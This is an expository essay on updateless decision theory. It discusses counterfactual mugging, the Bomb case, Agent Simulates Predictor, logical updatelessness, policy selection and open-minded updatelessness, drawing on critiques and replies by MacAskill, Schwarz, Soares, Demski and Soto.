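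A betting example shows what this changes. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win or lose it. An ordinary EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whichever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore expects to lose $7 over the ten games. An evidential agent who follows the cohesive theory compares strategies by her initial credences, so she bets on the Yankees every time and expects to win $7.

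Cohesive agents need no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, which Meacham says distinguishes his theory from McClennen's and Gauthier's. They also don't ignore what they learn, since a strategy can prescribe different acts for different credences.

He also considers the obvious complaint that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her *current* credences. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by those credences, the complaint is circular. If it means following the cohesive theory, the agent is already being reasonable. He thinks a version of the theory is right to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. This is a fair reply, but it means that any case in which the theory's prescriptions look terrible counts against it.

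The cohesive theory differs from UDT in that it has no programs or copies. In its causal version, an agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes if the forecast was made before she was born, because she cannot affect it. Meacham is also unsure what *ic* should be. He finds it arbitrary to use the agent's first credences, and prefers the credences she ought to have with no evidence. This choice matters because even an evidential agent who can bind herself will take both boxes if her initial credences already include their contents. Likewise, an agent whose initial credences included tails would refuse to pay Omega.

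### Why deliberate if the choice is settled?

Defenders of UDT describe the payment as carrying out a choice that lies in the agent's logical past. A reluctant payer may find this strange, because if the choice is already fixed, she might as well stop deliberating and see what she does.

Again, her deliberation is the computation that settles the choice. A reader commenting on Schwarz's critique *On Functional Decision Theory* quotes Soares's stronger claim that all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions. People write a program that compares actions and returns the best one precisely so that returning a worse one would be a contradiction.

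This is a good answer to the fatalist. An agent who stops thinking because her choice is settled has also settled it, probably badly.

But it gives her no reason to pay. A CDT agent's deliberation is also the computation that determines what she does, and it leads her to keep the $100. If she keeps it, then refusal was in her logical past all along, and she has broken no commitment. A broken promise requires an earlier promise, but the only choice in her logical past is the one her reasoning arrives at. "You have already chosen to pay" therefore can't be a premise in the argument for paying. That argument has to show that her reasoning *should* score policies by the prior, and the fact that her reasoning determines her choice doesn't show whether it should.

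### Guaranteed payoffs and the bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) says he thinks scoring by the prior is indefensible once the agent knows what her acts will bring. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that an agent who has no uncertainty about the state of the world or the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff, without needing to calculate expected utility. He is criticizing functional decision theory (FDT), but an updateless agent who pays Omega also violates the principle.

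In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The Left box is free but holds a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and otherwise left that box empty. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. It also left a note saying it had predicted she would take Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

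CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, while an FDT agent takes the box with the bomb. To see why, suppose that the simulation also saw a bomb in Left, and let burning be as bad as losing *D* dollars. If the agent ever finds the Left box empty, she takes it for free. Her two policies then compare as follows.

| On seeing a bomb in Left | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Expected loss |
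|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, so she loses nothing | She burns and loses *D* | 10⁻²⁴ · *D* |
| Take Right | She pays $100 | Left is empty, so she loses nothing | Just under $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy if 10⁻²⁴ · *D* is less than $100, so *D* must be less than $10²⁶, or about a trillion years of the world's present economic output. Most people's behaviour implies that they value their lives at less than this. For example, anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a risk of burning to death far greater than one in 10²⁴. An agent whose *D* was above $10²⁶ would take Right, which would also be the correct choice under UDT.

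So before the predictor acts, nearly everyone should want to be a person who takes Left. Critics can accept the whole table and still object that the agent is now looking at a bomb. The tiny probability of this happening was a reason not to worry about it beforehand, but it has happened. The savings in the first column occur only in a case she knows she is not in. Schwarz says the same about an agent who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 but refuses because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. He argues that how she got into the situation is irrelevant to what she should do in it, though he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

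A reader commenting on MacAskill's essay noticed that the story doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it naturally took Left. An agent who now sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor made a mistake and that her response to the bomb didn't affect the prediction, so UDT agents take Right. The disagreement remains only if the simulation saw a bomb.

Defenders of FDT stand by the verdict in that version. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends it on the grounds that agent and predictor both depend on the same decision procedure. Demski, replying to MacAskill, argues that a decision problem should include a well-specified way of putting agents into it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers do under that whole procedure. MacAskill's description includes the predictor and its error rate, so it already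 supplies the probabilities that make taking Left best.

MacAskill tried to show that judging by the prior is absurd. In his example, an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has tasted both and prefers hummus. Surely she shouldn't order avocado because of her prior. Demski replies that the best policy by her prior is to order whichever one she turns out to prefer. This answers the sandwich example, where that policy and updating recommend the same choice, but not the bomb case, where the best policy and updating recommend different ones. Demski has explained what "best" means for an updateless agent, but not why someone who is about to burn should want to do what is best in that sense.

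Guaranteed Payoffs has awkward results too. Suppose a good predictor offers an agent an unenforceable bet on a coin toss. It will pay her $2 when she wins only if it expects her to pay $1 when she loses. A policy of paying is worth an average of 50 cents a toss. But an agent who obeys the principle refuses to pay whenever she loses, because by then she knows exactly what each act will bring. The predictor expects this, so it never pays her when she wins. She can't take part in a favourable bet that two trustworthy people would readily make.

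### Is the better option a real one?

Soares denies that such agents pass up a guaranteed payoff. A critic says that the hitchhiker, once at the cash machine, could keep the $1,000 and still be safe in the city. Soares replies that, insofar as the driver read her correctly, she cannot both reach the city and keep the money. He compares the critic to someone who plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact twin and regrets missing the outcome in which she defects and the twin cooperates.

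He makes the point with a sillier problem, in which an agent can have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and *she is going to choose the bonk*. The cookie looks better, but taking it would contradict the problem's description, which doesn't specify what would happen if she took it. The hitchhiker's problem does specify what happens in such a case. If the hitchhiker would contradict the description by refusing to pay, she dies in the desert.

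Real drivers make mistakes, so Soares splits the problem into cases by treating an imperfect predictor as one that usually reasons correctly and otherwise guesses by tossing a coin. A driver who is right 99 per cent of the time therefore reads people correctly 98 per cent of the time and guesses in the other 2 per cent. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the hitchhiker's losses are as follows.

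| Policy | Driver reads her correctly (98%) | Driver guesses (2%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $500,500 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $990,000 |

When the driver guesses, refusing to pay is $500 better on average, and nobody disputes this. According to Soares, the rival theories also agree about how to combine cases, so they can disagree only about the first column, where the driver predicts perfectly and surviving without paying is a contradiction. He adds that it would be odd for an agent's behaviour to change completely when "certainly accurate" becomes "almost certainly accurate".

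The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a natural objection with Soares. The hitchhiker is already in the city, so if she refuses to pay, the driver must have misread her. In that case refusing is right, and she can do it with a clear conscience. Soares answers that she is wrongly treating the driver's accuracy as under her control. He also points out that an agent who reasons this way would, before any trip to the desert, pay to become someone who pays drivers, and that blackmailers can easily exploit her.

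Splitting the cases does show where the disagreement lies. In the first column, a CDT agent enters zero for refusing, because she holds her rescue fixed and imagines keeping the money. Soares enters $1,000,000, because he holds the driver's accuracy fixed instead of the rescue. But the split doesn't show which of them is right about what to hold fixed, and the agent remembers being rescued. This problem is harder to ignore in Bomb, where every agent who sees the bomb and takes Left is in the column where the predictor failed. That outcome is extremely rare, but it is possible, and the agent burns.

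The reply also doesn't help with counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $100 whenever the coin lands tails, whether or not it expects to get the money. An agent can refuse without contradicting anything she has observed or anything in the description of the problem, so keeping the $100 is a real option. If she should pay, it can only be because the payoff on heads still counts even though she knows she will never get it.

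### Cooperating with one's past self

A recent proposal treats UDT as part of a separate study of which commitments are worth making, rather than as a rival to CDT and EDT. Everyone agrees that it is good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail, at least against blackmailers who can foresee the refusal. On this view, an agent should therefore make a general commitment, as early as she can, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. When she later pays Omega, she is cooperating with her past self, though critics may be right to call the payment irrational.

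People often show this kind of loyalty, as when they get out of bed at six because they told themselves the night before that they would. The proposal also avoids claiming that the agent influences the past or that unreal worlds matter. But it replaces the third ground for paying with the first or second, because now there *was* a commitment. An agent who hears of all this only after the coin has landed has made no commitment. If she then uses ordinary updateful reasoning to decide whether to make the general commitment, she will make it with an exception for today. She also faces Kavka's difficulty again, because she must sincerely commit to acts that she expects to consider irrational when the time comes. Whether a person could keep such a commitment in front of the bomb is a psychological question.

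MacAskill's approach, which he calls global CDT, extends the causal theorists' point about cultivating a disposition to take one box. It applies CDT to characters and dispositions as well as acts, so an agent may find that refusing to pay is the right act but that someone who pays is the right sort of person to be. This works well for dispositions that an agent had time to acquire and others had time to notice, but it gives her no reason to pay if she first hears about the deal after the coin has landed tails.

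Schwarz objects to the idea that an earlier plan has any authority over a later act. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, he discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and the other box is empty. After choosing, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

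| Plan | If the forecast was one box | If the forecast was both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A causal agent who could choose a whole plan would reject the first row, because the last row is $50 better whatever the forecast was. If she makes the two choices in turn, she knows that she will later bet "right", so on Schwarz's version of CDT she should take one box, which gives the first row. Schwarz accepts this mismatch because a planner imagines controlling both choices, and the agent doesn't control both at either stage. He says that when deciding now, she should treat her future acts like those of another agent.

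The case doesn't count against UDT. An updateless agent who counts the forecast as depending on her policy picks the first row as a plan, expecting almost $125, and then carries it out. Still, Schwarz's general point applies to the agent facing Omega. She is choosing whether to hand over $100 or keep it, not choosing a policy. Defenders of UDT have to say that her choice of act also fixes what Omega's forecast was about.

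### Who ends up better off

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that CDT's followers do better among people already facing a blackmailer, and that FDT's followers do better only if one also counts the blackmail they never receive.

Sjölander makes the counting explicit. His measure is E(U(d)), the average utility in a population if a policy-maker could get everyone to follow decision theory *d*, for example through education. He proves that, under two assumptions, no theory scores higher than one he calls personal decision theory, or PDT. Despite the name, PDT is not a form of UDT. A PDT agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

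E(U(a, ε) | ε; m),

where ε stands for everything that makes her the particular agent she is and *m* is her own model of the world. CDT, as Sjölander defines it, has each agent choose the act that is best on average in her population. Suppose smoking would make 60 per cent of people better off and 40 per cent worse off, by equal amounts. If everyone followed CDT they would all smoke, and if everyone followed PDT only the 60 per cent would.

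He assumes first that the agents' models are correct, which for PDT means that each agent knows exactly what utility every act would bring *her*. He also assumes that a decision theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to perform. It follows that every PDT agent gets the most utility that any act could give her, so no other theory could give anyone more.

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption. The predictor may detect signs of how the agent makes decisions, so her way of deciding can affect what is in the box other than through her act. PDT agents take both boxes, as CDT agents do. Let Δ be the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast. Sjölander shows that, if the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, CDT and PDT beat EDT only when Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large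 one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is a tenth of a percentage point.

PDT and UDT therefore agree when nothing in the world responds to what the agent would do and she has all the information she needs. In other cases they are nearly opposite, since a PDT agent uses every fact about herself and an updateless agent sets aside even what she has seen. Sjölander's theorem is not evidence for UDT, but his measure is more favorable to it, because it scores a theory by what would happen if people had always followed it, including what would have been forecast about them.

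The second assumption also fails if somebody punishes people for the theory they follow rather than for their choices. MacAskill imagines a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake, and where he would hope that his child adopted any other theory. Schwarz imagines someone who gives FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents great ones. Sjölander assumes that Newcomb's predictor treats two theories alike if they lead everyone to take the same boxes. A persecutor, by contrast, may treat two agents differently because of their theories, even if they would make the same choice in every possible situation. No theory can protect its followers from this, and a persecutor could just as well target CDT.

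Yudkowsky and Soares set such problems aside as unfair. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand, including what she would have done had things gone differently. Schwarz objects that this test is not neutral. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Anyone who calls Newcomb's problem fair has already accepted that the contents depend on the agent's behaviour in the relevant sense.

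He also offers a case without a persecutor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT told people in this position to stay childless, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place stays childless and lives well. Among people who exist to make the choice, those who follow FDT do worse. They do better only if one also counts the people who would never have been born.

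## Choosing how much the deciding agent may know

Critics and defenders of UDT disagree about whether to act on the prior in counterfactual mugging, but they agree that it gives each side of Omega's fair coin a probability of one half. In most problems, an agent's prior also depends on how much it has computed. An agent that computes for a year will prove many theorems that it hadn't proved after a second, so its probabilities will change even if it observes nothing.

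UDT therefore needs a rule for when, in logical time, the agent chooses its policy. If the agent chooses very early, it knows few logical facts and may choose foolishly, but if it chooses late, it may already know the answer to a question it would have done better to treat as open. Decision theorists use the term logical updatelessness for choosing a policy without relying on some logical facts, as well as without relying on observations.

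### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a digit of pi. To show that it hasn't picked a convenient digit, it asks the agent for a large number, and she says one trillion. Omega then tells her that it will ask her for $100 if the trillionth digit is even. If the digit is odd, it will pay her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on being told that the digit was even.

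Before she computes the digit, she gives even and odd a probability of one half each. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 on average, the same as with the coin.

A coin that lands tails could have landed heads. But if the trillionth digit of pi is even, a world in which it is odd is contradictory, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including both "Omega pays her $10,000" and "Omega pays her nothing", so she can't deduce what her policy would earn in such a world. Soares and Fallenstein call claims about such worlds "counterpossibles" and argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs them.

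With enough time, the agent can also compute the digit herself and check whether Omega told the truth. Martín Soto, who has worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, argues that this makes Omega's forecast hard to define.

If Omega uses a coin, it can run a copy of the agent's algorithm, tell the copy that the coin landed tails, and see whether it pays. Nothing in the copy's thinking contradicts what Omega has told it. Suppose instead that Omega uses the trillionth digit, which is odd, and wants to know what the agent would do if told that it is even. The copy computes the digit, gets an odd number, and may conclude that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would have to alter the copy's calculation so that it came out even. Soto objects that nobody has a principled way to identify which part of a computation computes that digit's parity.

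*Doubts about Updatelessness* shows how bad this can get for a logical inductor. An inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs, called traders, buy and sell shares in mathematical claims. The price of a share is the inductor's probability for the claim. Some traders compute pi by well-known methods, while others use methods that nobody has invented yet, work in encrypted form, or estimate the digits by random sampling. Others check their own working and report an error if anyone has tampered with it. To make the market give a false digit a high probability, Omega would have to alter all these traders, then everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

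Omega could instead alter only the calculations it recognises, but then its forecast depends on which ones those are. Suppose two inductors both know the digit is odd and will pay only when paying costs them nothing real. The traders in inductor A compute pi in obscure ways, while those in inductor B use textbook methods. Omega edits the textbook methods and tells its copies of both inductors that the digit is even. A's copy still believes the digit is odd, so it concludes that the request isn't real and pays. B's copy now believes the digit is even, so it takes the request to be real and refuses. Omega therefore rewards A and not B because of how they compute pi. The essay concludes that the problem is unfair, since Omega responds to how the agent thinks rather than what it does.

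A reader of Soto's work replied that some part of the computation must compute the parity, even if nobody has a general method for finding it. He also suggested that the agent could treat the false branch as ordinary doubt about her arithmetic. Perhaps she has made a mistake and the digit is odd after all, and then her willingness to pay could earn her $10,000.

This needs no impossible worlds, but it supports paying only while she has enough doubt. If *q* is her probability that the digit is really odd, then paying has the higher expected value when 10,000*q* is greater than 100(1 − *q*), which is when *q* is above about 0.99 per cent. After a hurried calculation she might well be that unsure. If she checks the digit until her chance of error is one in a million, the prize has an expected value of one cent and she should keep the $100, whereas a logically updateless agent would still pay.

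### A weak agent instructing a stronger one

An obvious proposal is to treat logical facts as UDT1.1 treats observations, by choosing a complete mapping from everything the agent might learn to what it should do. Scott Garrabrant has explained why this is much harder with logical facts than with observations.

In the usual models of UDT, the agent knows all of logic from the start and later learns only what it observes, so it is as capable when it chooses the policy as it will ever be. It can write down "if heads, do this; if tails, do that", and its later selves can follow the instructions without further thought.

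An agent that learns logic gets more capable over time. The early agent can't list every theorem its later self might prove and say what to do about each one, because it may not be able to understand them. It has to choose a complicated program for its later self to run and trust that program. Garrabrant describes a logically updateless agent as handing control to a more powerful agent that it does not understand, whereas an agent that is updateless about observations hands control to a simple policy it does understand.

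He regards this as a case of what he calls robust delegation, in which a limited agent tries to get a more powerful one to act on its behalf. He says the limited agent is usually a human and the powerful one an AI. In logical updatelessness they are the same agent at different times, but this doesn't make the early agent any better at judging the later one's reasoning.

Garrabrant thinks that past and future selves can avoid conflict only if the same simple source of control governs the agent throughout. The early agent must be able to follow this source, and the later agent must use all its additional power to serve it. This is demanding because the later agent has to keep following a rule far less sophisticated than its own reasoning.

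### Agent Simulates Predictor

Extra computing power can also hurt an agent in an ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. Gary Drescher devised the example, now known as Agent Simulates Predictor, as a challenge to UDT. The predictor is not powerful enough to simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. But the agent can simulate the predictor completely.

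The agent begins by running its simulation, which tells it whether the opaque box is full.

| Result of the simulation | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Once the agent has derived the prediction, it treats that prediction as a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on its choice. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction is, so it takes both. The predictor knows that agents with this decision theory and this much computing power reason this way, so it leaves the box empty. The agent learns this from its simulation and leaves with $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation could have regarded the prediction as depending on its choice, taken one box, and left with $1,000,000.

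The agent never looked inside the box, so ignoring observations doesn't help. It lost the million through pure calculation.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through a formal version by Vladimir Slepnev. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but has time only for proofs up to a certain length. The agent uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a weaker set of axioms, and has no such limit. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and acts on the first proof it finds.

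If the box is full, the agent can prove this by tracing the predictor's computation. It then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes both again. The predictor can prove all this quickly, so it leaves the box empty.

The outcome changes if the two swap their methods of proof, so that the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length and the predictor uses PA with no limit. ZFC can prove that PA proves only true statements, so the agent can show that it will take one box if and only if PA proves that it will. It therefore proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a better result and takes one box. The predictor eventually proves that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box.

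The agent loses when it can trace the predictor's computation without recognising that the result depends on its own choice. Knowing the prediction is not enough to cause the loss, since each side can work out what the other will do in both versions. In the failing version, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. One reader suggested that this choice might still be right, because the agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent.

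The same thing can happen between two players. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human can't predict the UDT agent in detail but knows that it is a good predictor, so he writes 9. The UDT agent predicts this and writes 1, its best response, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9 even though the UDT agent is the better predictor.

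Nesov suggested that an agent facing Drescher's predictor might decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor can work out what it will do. The agent would have to make this choice before running its simulation, while it still has good reason to think that taking one box leads to a full box.

### Letting an early inductor choose the policy

Demski's policy selection formalizes the idea of deciding early and thinking later. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that an agent whose logical inductor will run for *n* steps should choose a policy after only *f*(*n*) steps, where *f* grows much more slowly than *n*. The agent uses the inductor's probabilities at that point to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list, and picks the best. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's probabilities at step *n* as input and returns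 an action, so the early choice determines how the agent will use the results of the later computation.

In the pi version of counterfactual mugging, suppose the trillionth digit is too hard for the early inductor to compute. It assigns even and odd a probability of about one half each, so it picks a policy of paying. By the time Omega asks for the money, the later inductor may have computed the digit, but the policy is still to pay.

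The early inductor hasn't ruled out an odd digit, so it can estimate what would happen if the digit were odd, just as it estimates anything else it hasn't computed. It doesn't need a description of a contradictory world. Demski thinks this is as close to a theory of logical counterfactuals as an agent can get. On his view, no single set of counterfactuals is correct; an agent gets a different view of the problem at each level of computing power, and some of these views have most of the properties people want.

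In Agent Simulates Predictor, suppose the predictor runs for fewer steps than the later inductor but for many more than the early one. The predictor can then reproduce the early inductor's choice of policy, and it fills the box if that policy takes one box. The early inductor can't yet compute the forecast but expects it to match the policy, so it picks a policy of taking one box and gets the million. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take one box, the early inductor can do slightly better with a policy that takes one box just over 95 per cent of the time. Its average payoff is then almost $1,000,050.

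Policy selection can also handle a case in which the agent's existence depends on its choice. A creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the creator predicts that the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never having existed. The early inductor picks a policy of planting if it doesn't yet know that it exists. That ignorance may be hard to arrange, because an inductor that starts with axioms about itself, or with sensory data, might immediately infer its own existence.

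The main problem is that the theory doesn't specify how to choose *f*. If *f* is the base-10 logarithm, an inductor that will run for a billion steps chooses its policy after nine, when its probabilities might be absurd. A faster-growing *f* makes the early inductor's probabilities more reasonable, but also lets it compute more digits of pi, and it will refuse Omega's offer on any digit it already knows to be even. Demski accepts that an agent willing to pay on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. His results also hold only in the limit, as *n* grows without bound. He calls the method a "dirty trick", though one that solves more problems at once than any other he knows of.

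A reader suggested adding more stages, so that an even earlier inductor would choose how the early one should choose. Soto, who tried something similar with Demski, thinks this only moves the problem. Each added stage protects the agent from more facts that might spoil its choice, but the first inductor in the chain has to decide with even less knowledge.

The policy also stays fixed once the early inductor has picked it. The program may be able to consider better policies and imitate them, but this isn't guaranteed. Policy selection therefore doesn't show how an agent could keep thinking about which policy to use while still keeping to its earlier choice. Demski also believes that, whichever growing function he uses for *f*, policy selection fails on the Troll Bridge problem, in which an agent can reason itself into never crossing a safe bridge.

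### Ignoring observations but using every computation

The agent could avoid choosing *f* by setting aside its observations and using every logical fact it can compute. This is close to Dai's original formula, which doesn't restrict what the mathematical intuition may use. One of Soto's readers defended this approach, arguing that it never discourages clear thinking. He was willing to give up some money in strange cases to avoid what he called the mess of being updateless about logic.

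An agent that follows this rule still pays Omega when a coin lands tails, leaves the $1,000 in the transparent boxes problem, and pays the driver in the city. But if Omega replaces the coin with a digit she can compute, she refuses to pay whenever the digit is even. She also loses the million in Agent Simulates Predictor, because she computes the forecast before choosing.

How much this matters depends on how often such cases come up. The reader doubted that many people will ever face a mugging based on a digit of pi. Soto agreed but thinks bargaining between agents who can predict each other has the same structure, since one side can lose by working out what the other will do. The reader answered that Soto's bargaining examples seemed to show logical updatelessness leading to terrible decisions, and so gave little reason to want it.

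Soto also doubts that one can always separate logical facts from empirical ones, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that there is no sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The reader's practical answer was to define an agent by a prior over possible worlds and a channel through which it receives observations. The agent sets aside what comes through the channel and uses whatever it calculates internally.

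This may draw the line in an odd place. Suppose the agent looks up the trillionth digit in a printed table and sees that it is even. What she reads there is an observation, so she sets it aside and pays Omega. If she computes the digit in her head instead, she refuses to pay. Her knowledge of pi is the same in both cases, and so is Omega's offer.

The reader also thought that an agent who expected many logical muggings could bind herself in advance, perhaps by building another agent that would pay. Soto thinks this brings back the original difficulty, because the agent would have to choose what to bind herself to before thinking much about anything.

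### Revising the prior for possibilities one had missed

Early choices can also go wrong when the agent has failed to think of some possibility. She assigns it no probability at all, not even a low one, so a policy based on her prior may make no provision for it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that when such an agent conceives of something new, she should ask what prior she ought to have had at the start if she had thought of it then. She should then follow the policy that would have been best by that prior, as far as her past actions still allow.

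Their example is based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare (keep driving straight). Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If he expects her to dare whatever he does, he swerves. If he expects her to swerve when he dares, he dares. So the best policy by Alice's prior is to always dare.

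Alice now sees the other driver dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that he may be crazy, meaning he would dare whatever her policy was. Let *p* be the probability she should have assigned to this at the start.

| Alice's response when he dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An open-minded Alice swerves if *p* is above one tenth. If she thinks she should have treated the two types as equally likely, daring is worth −5 on average and she swerves. If she thinks *p* should have been one twentieth, daring is worth −0.5 and she dares, even though the other driver has already dared. She has revised her prior without updating on what she saw. An updateful agent would swerve whatever the value of *p*, because swerving gets −1 and daring gets −10.

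She could instead keep judging her policy by the prior of her less aware self, but then she would always dare and crash into every crazy driver. *Open-minded updatelessness* acknowledges that the two approaches can give different answers and says that the revised prior is better.

Open-mindedness makes Alice easier to exploit. A normal predictor can foresee that if he dares, she will think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he dares and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps the old policy whenever revising it would expose the agent to this exploitation. An Alice who follows this version always dares, so normal predictors swerve, but she crashes into crazy drivers. If normal predictors and crazy drivers are equally likely, she averages −5, while the Alice who can be exploited never does worse than −1. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always avoid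 this kind of exploitation and also always be best by the revised prior, and they prefer the rule that is best by the revised prior.

Their proposal leaves open how Alice should arrive at the revised prior. It also sets logical uncertainty aside, so on its own it doesn't cover the trillionth digit of pi. Alice has always known that the digit might be even or odd, so computing it gives her no new possibility to consider. According to a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the original idea also allowed another kind of revision, in which the agent reflects on the principles for setting priors and changes her mind about them.

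Demski builds on this idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. He imagines that Omega returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week instead. Under the agent's prior, each week's deal is worth $4,950 on average, so an agent following UDT never stops paying. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 because a coin landed tails two years ago. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

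He thinks the underlying problem is with learning. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but a broad prior includes some very strange worlds. In one of them, which he calls Lizard World, lizards will richly reward the agent if its policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. If the agent gives Earth and Lizard World equal weight, it will refuse Omega's offer on Earth whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. Even if Lizard World has a weight of only 1 per cent, a reward of $500,000 is enough. Under UDT, the agent still acts on its prior even if it has seen overwhelming evidence that it lives on Earth.

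One remedy is a condition that Demski calls eventual learning. The agent may act on an out-of-date prior, but it must eventually add every fact to that prior. It could still pay Omega on many separate coins, since each toss would be recent, but if asked repeatedly to pay on the same toss, it would eventually stop. Demski isn't sure that rationality requires this condition. He uses it to show that UDT can refuse to learn, although people who apply UDT usually assume that the agent has learned what problem it faces.

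Demski imagines a critic who objects that an updateless agent departs from the best response to its actual situation only when it has a good reason, and that eventual learning requires it to ignore that reason. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior is a good reason only if the prior deserves trust. Suppose people could build an AI that followed UDT and shared their values exactly, but they knew only that their own prior was one of two candidates. If the AI gave each candidate equal weight and never updated, it might do something catastrophic according to their actual prior, so they would surely want it to find out which candidate was theirs.

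This is a strong argument against keeping one's first prior fixed, but it doesn't include a rule for when the agent should stop paying. Demski also considers letting the possible worlds bargain with one another, which might justify paying Omega a limited number of times, but he only sketches how this would work.

### Learning a fact and using it later

Soto thinks all these proposals face the same conflict, in that an agent can't have both the full value of information and the full benefit of ignorance. Standard decision theory has theorems showing that free information generally helps an agent and never lowers her expected utility, as long as nothing else responds to her having learned it. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi might help her with many problems she can't foresee. But if she lets the digit affect her reply to Omega, she loses the benefit of a policy that covers both parities.

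He considers the suggestion that she learn everything and then decide which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, they have already influenced her. If it doesn't, she is being updateless and has to choose how to treat the facts without using them.

Yudkowsky objects to describing an updateless agent as afraid of information. Such an agent can learn whatever it likes, since it responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but says the difficulty is deciding beforehand which later actions should depend on which facts.

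Another reply to Soto develops this into a procedure with stages. The agent may already know a fact, as long as she doesn't use it when choosing a policy for responding to it. She can then apply the policy immediately. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent could run the simulation and learn that the box is full, which turns the problem into the transparent boxes problem. She then chooses a policy without using what she learned, through reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow. The policy she chooses is to take one box, so she leaves the $1,000 behind.

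Delayed use also works when Omega relies on a digit of pi. The agent can compute the digit, use it to answer a television quiz question, and still pay Omega. Her policy covers the two occasions separately, so she loses nothing by knowing the digit. Soto himself notes that if she could foresee exactly when the digit would be useful, she could arrange to use it only then.

This reduces the conflict considerably, because the agent no longer has any reason to stay ignorant. But it is hard for her to keep what she knows out of part of her own reasoning, and nobody has shown how to do this in general. It also doesn't improve the reasoning that picks the policy. If Alice's policy makes no provision for crazy drivers, she will still crash even if she learns all about them. Soto says that an updateless agent can use its prior to choose any way of responding to new information, but can't later change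 its mind about which way was best.

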